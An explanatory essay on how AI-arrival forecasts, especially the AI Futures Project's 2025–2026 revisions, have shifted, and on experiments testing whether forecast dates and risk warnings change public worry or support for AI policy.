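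In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the AI 2027 scenario with actual events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Progress on the measures they could quantify was about 65 percent as fast as predicted, so a year of the scenario was taking about 18 months. The best score on a standard programming test had risen from 72 percent to 74.5 percent by mid-2025, short of the predicted 85 percent. OpenAI's revenue, however, had reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. By July, new data had raised the estimate of overall progress to about 75 percent of the predicted pace.

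In April, the forecast dates began to move earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had estimated that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every 5.5 months, and revised this to every 4 to 4.5 months.

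Kokotajlo also reduced the task length he requires of an automated coder from three years to one, because a new Anthropic model had impressed him. If task length keeps doubling every four months, this change of judgement alone brings the date forward by about six months, since going from one year to three takes log₂(3) ≈ 1.6 doublings.

By August the group preferred a different measure, called uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assume in their simplest version that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the doubling took five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The wait is then

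5 × log₂[(20 − 1) / (2 − 1)] ≈ 5 × 4.25 ≈ 21 months,

which gives May 2028. Kokotajlo's overall median, based mainly on a fuller model in which the doublings get faster, was November 2027. Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030. The group found it encouraging that uplift, task length and company revenue all pointed to similar dates. It also acknowledged that its members might have subconsciously chosen estimates that confirmed their existing views.

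### The reasoning behind the November forecast

In METR's November estimates, the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, and AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI had multiplied the pace by 1.7. One way to get this figure is 2<sup>0.8</sup> ≈ 1.74, which assumes that the causes of the acceleration multiply rather than add.

An AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 put events five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of the three models, which used Kokotajlo's settings, had implied less than a 4 percent chance that AI would speed up progress this much by November. The group then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

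| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in research speed from each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027, if better software alone can sustain the explosion |
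| Full model, keeping only simulations with an acceleration of about 1.7 in November | February 2027 |

The six results span about 16 months, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the forecasts were independent. Several of the methods use information from Anthropic, much of it covering only a few months, so an error in it would shift several dates together. The latest date comes from staff reports, which Lifland and colleagues think may be too optimistic about AI, though they also think that method's assumption of steady exponential growth may be too cautious.

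The February date, the earliest, warrants the most caution. With Kokotajlo's August settings, fewer than 400 of 10,000 simulations would reach an acceleration of 1.7 by November. The date therefore comes from extreme cases of a model that had just failed to predict the present. When the group also required the simulations to match a lower estimate for May, the predicted date moved later.

A surprise this large could mean the model was wrong, METR's estimate was too high, or both. An overall acceleration of only 1.3 would not have surprised METR and would have been much easier to reconcile with the August forecasts. Lifland and colleagues mainly looked for faults in their model and reached no firm conclusion. Mowshowitz thinks forecasters should have made a large part of this revision months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast their internal work was going.

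### Whether the demands changed with the dates

The AI Futures Project did not ask for less when its forecast dates moved later. In January 2026, it said it still believed that AGI might arrive soon and that people should prepare for this. It was already working on Plan A, a much more demanding request than anything in *AI 2027*. Lifland told AXRP that the new scenario would show governments acting as the group hoped they would, and would probably assume AGI in about 2030 by default. The November forecast then led to a call for an immediate industry-wide pause.

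Forecasters can consistently postpone the date and still call for the same action. After the December revision, Kokotajlo still gave about a 20 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2027, and the case for preparations that take two years depends far more on that chance than on the median. The group also believes that companies do not yet know how to align such a system, which would still be dangerous if AGI arrived in 2030.

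Even so, the group made a stronger request when a forecast date moved earlier and never softened one when a date moved later. Critics could fairly ask which forecast would persuade it that a pause was unnecessary. If no plausible date would, its case for a pause rests on the difficulty of alignment, and it should expect critics to dispute that instead.

Other people's requests do seem to vary with their forecasts. In the November debate hosted by Patel, Ege Erdil, whose median forecast for full automation is 2040, thought it was too early to pause AI development. But he and Kokotajlo agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may later need a global treaty on superintelligence.

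### Earlier promises and their effect on funding

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 40 years. In 1965 he wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person could do.

Governments began judging such promises before 1985. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that AI had fallen far short of what its researchers had promised, and British funding for the field shrank. American defence officials also cut their support in the 1970s. But when Simon's deadline arrived in 1985, AI was booming and governments were again spending heavily on it.

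Japan's Fifth Generation project was one reason for the boom. In 1982 the Japanese trade ministry began a ten-year programme to build computers that could reason and eventually converse in ordinary language. Fear of losing to Japan helped justify funding for the American Strategic Computing Initiative and Britain's Alvey programme. The project ended in 1992 without reaching its most ambitious goals, and ordinary computers had improved so quickly that its specialised machines had lost much of their advantage. The ministry nevertheless started another ten-year computing programme that year.

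These cases suggest that reviewers and rivals affect funding more than the passing of a forecast date does. British researchers lost funding when an outsider compared their results with their promises, well before Simon's forecast date. In Japan, the missed goals discredited one approach to AI more than they discredited public spending on advanced computers.

Some old forecasts have lasted much better. According to the AI Futures Project, Shane Legg has given even odds of human-level AI by 2028 since about 2001, and Ray Kurzweil has predicted it for 2029 since 1999. Hans Moravec made a similar argument from the computing power of the brain, but he moved his forecast from 2010, the date he gave in 1988, to 2040 in 1999. Legg's estimate, which he repeated in 2011, is still pending, but it was far closer to what many experts now expect than most forecasts of its time.

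### Whether the date always recedes

Individual forecasters' records provide another way to test the charge that the predicted arrival of AGI keeps moving later as time passes. The table shows the wait until AGI implied by Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts. The April 2026 dates come from applying the shift of about a year and a half that Kokotajlo and colleagues reported.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Kokotajlo's wait | Lifland's median | Lifland's wait |
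|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 8 years | 2060 | 39 years |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 3½ years | 2038 | 14½ years |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 3 years | 2031 | 6 years |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | 5 years | Start of 2035 | 9 years |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | 3 years | About mid-2033 | 7 years |

The charge fits the nine months after *AI 2027* came out, when Kokotajlo pushed his date back by about two and a half years, but not the record as a whole. Both men expected a much shorter wait in April 2026 than in 2021, and the November forecast shortened it again.

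A forecast date can recede even if the forecaster made no error. Suppose a forecaster believes that AGI has a 20 percent chance of arriving in any given year. The median wait is then always about three years, so each year without AGI moves the median date back by a year, even though the underlying estimate hasn't changed. This explanation becomes less plausible as more years pass without AGI. If the 20 percent figure were right, the chance of 15 years passing without AGI would be 0.8<sup>15</sup>, or about 3.5 percent.

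Other forecasters' dates moved in both directions too. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the estimated chance of AI fully automating AI research before 2028, partly because progress that year had not been unusually fast. A model by Davidson originally gave 2040 for AGI, but with newer figures for computing power and algorithms it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

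The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is a useful example of a shortened timeline because he had been on the sceptical side. On the Limitless Podcast, he suggested a 60 percent chance of AGI by 2040. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

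AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by autumn 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Toby Ord had objected that there was very little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions or open new fields of mathematics. Patel replied that AI research needs these abilities less, since companies mostly want methods that measurably improve their models. He added that AI is very good at trying many combinations of known ideas.

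Critics of the essay doubted that progress in AI research is so easy to measure. One of them, Patel (2026), argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that most of the work is defining a measure that a model cannot game. Patel suggests several, including how well a model predicts text it has not seen and how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. Kaplan's objections to using text prediction to limit AI also apply here.

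Patel's change of mind shows that a sceptic can move towards an earlier date, but it is not independent support for the AI Futures Project. Both relied on METR's report, and Patel thanked Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for working on significant parts of the essay.

### What a missed date costs, and how to limit the damage

Lifland told AXRP that the response to *AI 2027* was larger than the team had expected. The title was one reason so many readers focused on the date, and some were annoyed to learn that 2027 was not the team's median forecast.

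The later forecasts made the authors seem to have pushed their dates back further than they had. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project complained that The Guardian and other newspapers had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median, or a similar figure, from the new model. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. The group acknowledged that it had not displayed its old medians very prominently. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* treated the new dates as a reprieve, although most of the change came from corrections to the model.

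A missed date should damage a forecaster's credibility more if the forecaster gave it a higher probability. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2027 and a sceptic gives 20 percent. If AGI does not arrive by then, the sceptic will have given that outcome eight times the probability the forecaster did, 80 percent against 10. If the forecaster had said 50 percent, the ratio would be only 1.6. A lower stated probability protects the forecaster's credibility only if listeners remember it, and most will find the forecast's title easier to remember.

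A range is more informative than a single year, but a very wide range is hard to test. In August, Kokotajlo gave an 80 percent chance that an automated coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030. Lifland's equivalent range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Lifland may have judged the uncertainty better, but if no automated coder arrives, that will count against Kokotajlo's forecast decades sooner.

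Anthropic forecast powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027 but never gave a clear probability. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that "we expect" sounds like more than 50 percent, while other statements by the company sound less sure. Redwood Research expected events to clearly falsify the forecast by mid-2027. It also expected AI to speed up research engineering at the leading companies by only about a factor of two by early 2027. But Anthropic's overall progress had already doubled by November, which requires more than doubling the speed of research engineering, so Redwood Research's forecast may have been too cautious.

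When forecasters publicly grade their own predictions, readers can see which parts failed. In its August review, the AI Futures Project estimated that real progress had moved at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. The scenario had also predicted that China would merge its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, and the review noted that this had apparently not happened. Forecasters who publicly admit a miss before critics find it probably regain some trust.

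Forecasters who grade their own predictions still choose the measures. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65 percent figure from February mostly reflected test scores and data-centre construction, while the estimated speed-up of AI research was only 17 percent of what the scenario had predicted. The project pointed out in reply that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's prediction. In August the project dropped the mid-2025 test scores from its calculation because they were old. One of those scores had been far behind schedule, so leaving it out probably raised the average. An outside grader using measures fixed in advance would avoid such doubts.

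Missed short-range predictions do not always discredit the long-range date. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* argues that overestimating some test scores should not change the views of forecasters as a whole by much. But people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores, so the misses should count more against their views.

A missed forecast also does less damage if forecasters stated its conditions beforehand. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not made clear whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Its supplementary material implied that they did, but some of its members assumed they did not. It then decided to forecast what would happen if development went as fast as technically possible, and the November forecast also assumes no deliberate slowdown. OpenAI had already paused training of its strongest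 models in September, so the group would need to say before the end of 2027 whether a longer pause would count as a deliberate slowdown.

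## Whether forecasts change what people believe and support

Campaigners who quote an early date for transformative AI usually hope it will make people more worried and more willing to support action. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises an experiment with 2,440 American adults in which political scientists Anil Menon of UC Merced and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University tested whether it does.

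### Changing the date

In March 2024, Menon and Zhang randomly divided participants into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. The date was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The fourth group read no forecast. Everyone then estimated when AI would take over their own job and other people's, said how worried they were, and rated policies such as a universal basic income, limits on automation and funding for retraining.

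Earlier dates generally did not increase worry about job loss or support for these policies. Taken together, the three groups that read a forecast were modestly more worried about unemployment than the fourth group, but no more supportive of the policies. Comparing the three groups with each other is the better test of whether the date matters, because they all read about the same kind of AI. The difference between them and the fourth group measures the effect of reading about job-destroying AI at all.

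According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 date significantly raised worry by itself, perhaps because people found it more credible than imminent disruption, though the result could also be due to chance. A significant result for 2060 and an insignificant one for 2026 do not show that the later date raised worry more, unless those two groups also differed significantly from each other.

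The experiment could have missed a small effect. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and the margin of error for the difference between two groups was about

1.96 × √(1/610 + 1/610) ≈ 0.11 standard deviations.

A forecast with an earlier date is unlikely to have a large effect on people's answers. The real effect could still be 0.05 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically vary), which might matter to a campaign that reaches millions of people.

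An early date may not have been news to people. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, a 2024 report on the AIMS survey, found that American adults questioned in 2023 typically expected AGI within two years and superintelligence within five. But then a date of 2060 should have reassured people, and it did not. Many people may have no settled idea of when AI will reach a milestone. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take an expert eight hours. The public's median answer was 2037, while the experts' was 2030.

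Another explanation is that nearness in time matters less than psychologists thought. Menon and Zhang drew on construal-level theory, which holds that people think about distant events abstractly and near ones concretely. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* repeated the classic experiments with 11,775 people from 27 countries and regions. Distance in time changed how abstractly people thought by 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original study.

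Making a danger feel personal may work better than making it feel imminent. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), people spent about six minutes writing a story about their own lives with an AI system's help. In one story, cuts to science funding meant the writer had to wait 14 months to see a medical specialist. In another, a cyberattack on satellites disrupted everyday life. The writers felt closer to the problem than people who read an expert's story on the same topic, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites.

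Their support for the related policies rose much less evenly, by 0.16 standard deviations for science funding and 0.54 for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues also changed the policy questions between the two experiments, so the topic may not explain the whole difference. Neither experiment was about AI, but the results suggest that a campaign that makes people feel close to a risk won't necessarily win their support for a particular law.

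### Whether stories of extinction distract people

The AI Now Institute and other critics argue that talk of AGI draws attention away from the harm AI already does. If this happens to individual readers, they would care less about bias or lost jobs after reading about human extinction. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested for this effect in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024.

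Most participants read five headlines with short introductions, which ChatGPT had rewritten from real news stories in the style of The New York Times. One group read about existential threats, another about immediate harms and a third about benefits, while a control group read no headlines. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm and, in the later experiments, how likely the harm was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The table shows how the ratings of people who read about existential threats differed from the control group's.

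| Rating | Scale | First test | Repeat in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. At the usual 5 percent threshold, three or four of them would look true by chance even if all were false, so they corrected for the number of tests. Only three results in the table remained significant: both increases in AI's perceived ability to cause existential harm, and the February increase for immediate harm.

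The best evidence of distraction is the 0.42-point fall in the perceived impact of immediate harm, but this fall narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not reappear in June. Participants also still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

This is good evidence that a few headlines do not make people forget present harms. It is weaker evidence about governments, because a person can worry about two dangers at once, but a committee working on one bill has less time for others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes that the finding does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Even the control group had lived through a year of prominent warnings about extinction, so Hoes and Gilardi measured the effect of five more headlines, which may be much smaller than the effect of all the earlier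 ones.

### Longer warnings and the choice of message

Longer texts can change some opinions in a single sitting. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 people in the United States excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks, including a call for immediate measures "with the clock ticking". Afterwards, the readers viewed AI's effect on society less favourably and had less confidence in safety testing. Their views on whether AI would replace human workers hardly changed.

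The result for society is the more convincing of the two, because readers answered the same question before and after. Hou and colleagues used different questions about safety testing the second time, which could account for some of the change. They also did not compare these 97 readers with people who had read something else, so some readers may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Among the experiment's 718 other readers, it made little difference whether a text described AI in human terms. A warning's content may therefore matter more than its style, at least on first reading. Hou and colleagues note that small effects could build up over repeated exposure.

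A talk can apparently have a large effect on the views of people who choose to attend. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the answers of 89 people before and after a book talk and discussion at Harvard. Their median estimate of the existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 percent, and people who knew least about the subject shifted most. But the study had no control group, the speaker was one of its authors, and an audience whose median estimate is already 50 percent before the talk is unusual.

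Campaigners have also tested which warnings people find compelling. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time from a set of 18 and asked them to pick the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. The team suggests that people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth, which would make scenarios such as *AI 2027* seem unrealistic.

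This method ranks messages against one another, so it cannot show whether even the top-ranked message changes anyone's mind. Jobs were the best theme in this test, but Menon and Zhang's participants did not become more supportive of new policies after reading about jobs. People in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups cared deeply about their jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility and rarely connected the risk to politics, which may explain this result.

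A single message can sometimes change people's views on AI policy. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 people in which a positive message about AI's environmental effects lowered support for regulation. Menon and Zhang's result may therefore be specific to dates, jobs or the policies they chose.

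### Support for a pause and trust in companies

Many Americans already supported slowing AI development in 2025. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a poll from that summer in which 67 percent favoured a temporary pause on AI that can outperform people at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place", and 16 percent opposed it. In the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 64 percent wanted an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. The institute campaigns for such limits, and both questions attach an appealing condition to the pause. A question that also mentioned delayed medicines might get less support.

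Opinion on the speed of AI development seems to have changed little during 2026. In February, 63 percent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly. In September, the month of Amodei's call for a slowdown, 64 percent gave a similar answer in AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

The two polls are less alike than these figures suggest. Pew reported 16 percent as "not sure", whereas *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) gives three answers for the September poll that add up to 99 percent. Without the unsure group, Pew's share would rise from 63 percent to 75 percent (63 / 84). The polls show no surge of alarm, but they are consistent with a moderate change in either direction.

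Campaigners may need to change people's priorities more than their opinions. In June 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues' organisation polled about 2,000 people in each of five countries, and respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Even if a forecast left support for a pause at two-thirds, it could have a political effect by persuading some of those supporters to base their vote on the issue.

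People's distrust of AI companies might make the companies' warnings less persuasive. Gallup (2026) found that 27 percent of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent a year earlier. In August 2026, Amodei denied that warnings from AI leaders were the main reason for the public's negative view of AI, and instead blamed a "crisis of trust" in companies and governments that goes back decades (quoted in Willison, 2026).

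That may be true, but Amodei offered no test of it, and people who expect a company to behave badly may still believe its warning that its product is dangerous. Researchers could test this by giving all participants the same warning, attributed to a company's chief executive for half of them and to a university scientist for the other half.

### Officials, investors and donors

No published experiment seems to have given different AI timelines to randomly chosen officials, investors or donors, although many forecasters write mainly for them. Surveys that include such people measure only their existing views. For example, Interview Query's *New Research Says AI Hype Is Everywhere* reports that 80 percent of investors and 58 percent of the public expected AI to benefit society over the next five years. Forecasts could have made investors more optimistic, or people who were already optimistic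 could have been more likely to become investors.

Experiments with decision-makers are feasible. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study of how companies adopt AI, with 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain. A similar study could show officials different forecast dates for the arrival of transformative AI and ask them to divide a hypothetical budget.

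It is hard to predict from studies of the public how specialists and officials will respond to forecasts. Specialists might respond less to a single message, since people who already knew the subject changed their views less at the Harvard talk and in Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiment on science funding. But unlike someone who reads one paragraph in an online survey, officials may hear a forecast from several advisers over several years, and they have the power to act on it.

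### When a new model causes both the forecast and the decision

Even a close match between forecasts and decisions can be misleading, because progress in AI may cause both. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) discusses the claim that talk of existential risk increased investment in AI. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and faster development then made people worry about existential risk. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) reports a change in public attitudes between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT's release also makes this change hard to interpret, because people were using new products and hearing new forecasts at the same time.

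An invented example shows how strong the false impression can be. Suppose researchers study 200 three-month periods across many countries, and an impressive new model appears in 100 of them. Forecasters move their dates earlier in 80 of the periods with a new model and 10 of those without one. Ministers never read the forecasts, but they see the new models and respond to them, increasing AI safety spending in 40 percent of the periods with a new model and 10 percent of the others.

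| | Periods | Spending increases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters moved their dates earlier | 90 | 33 | 37% |
| They did not | 110 | 17 | 15% |

Ministers act more than twice as often when the forecasts change, even though the forecasts don't influence them. If the researchers looked only at periods with a new model, the difference would disappear. In practice, they would have to judge how impressive each model was, and any error in that judgement would leave some of the false effect.

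### A study that could separate them

One way to isolate a forecast's effect is to study a forecast that changed when AI had not. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 revision comes close. It moved the predicted date for fully automated programming several years later, mostly because the group corrected its own model. Researchers could compare the grants that AI safety funders approved in the two months before and after the revision. If the forecast mattered, funders should have become more willing to support projects that take longer to produce results. Global health grants could serve as a comparison, because the date of transformative AI should affect them much less.

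Suppose the share of AI safety grants for projects lasting more than three years rose from 30 to 40 percent, while the share in global health rose from 50 to 52 percent. The estimated effect would be

(40 − 30) − (52 − 50) = 8 percentage points.

Subtracting the change in global health removes influences that both fields share, such as the end of a budget year. The researchers would have to choose the dates and define a slow project before seeing the grants, and check that funders had heard about the revision.

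They would also need a period without a major new model, which is hard to find now that releases are so frequent. A short period would be enough to measure the effect on investors, who can trade within minutes, and on funders that can approve a grant in two weeks. It would miss most of the effect on a legislature that takes a year to pass a law.

Randomised briefings could test whether a forecast's date influences legislators, even if new AI models kept appearing during the study. When a forecasting group publishes a revision, researchers could brief every legislator's office that agreed to take part, but include the new date in only half of the briefings, chosen at random. The other offices would receive the date three months later. Both groups would be exposed to any new model at the same time, so a clear difference in the questions they asked or the bills they supported would be evidence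 that the date mattered. But staff in different offices talk to one another, so some would learn the date early and the study would probably underestimate its effect.
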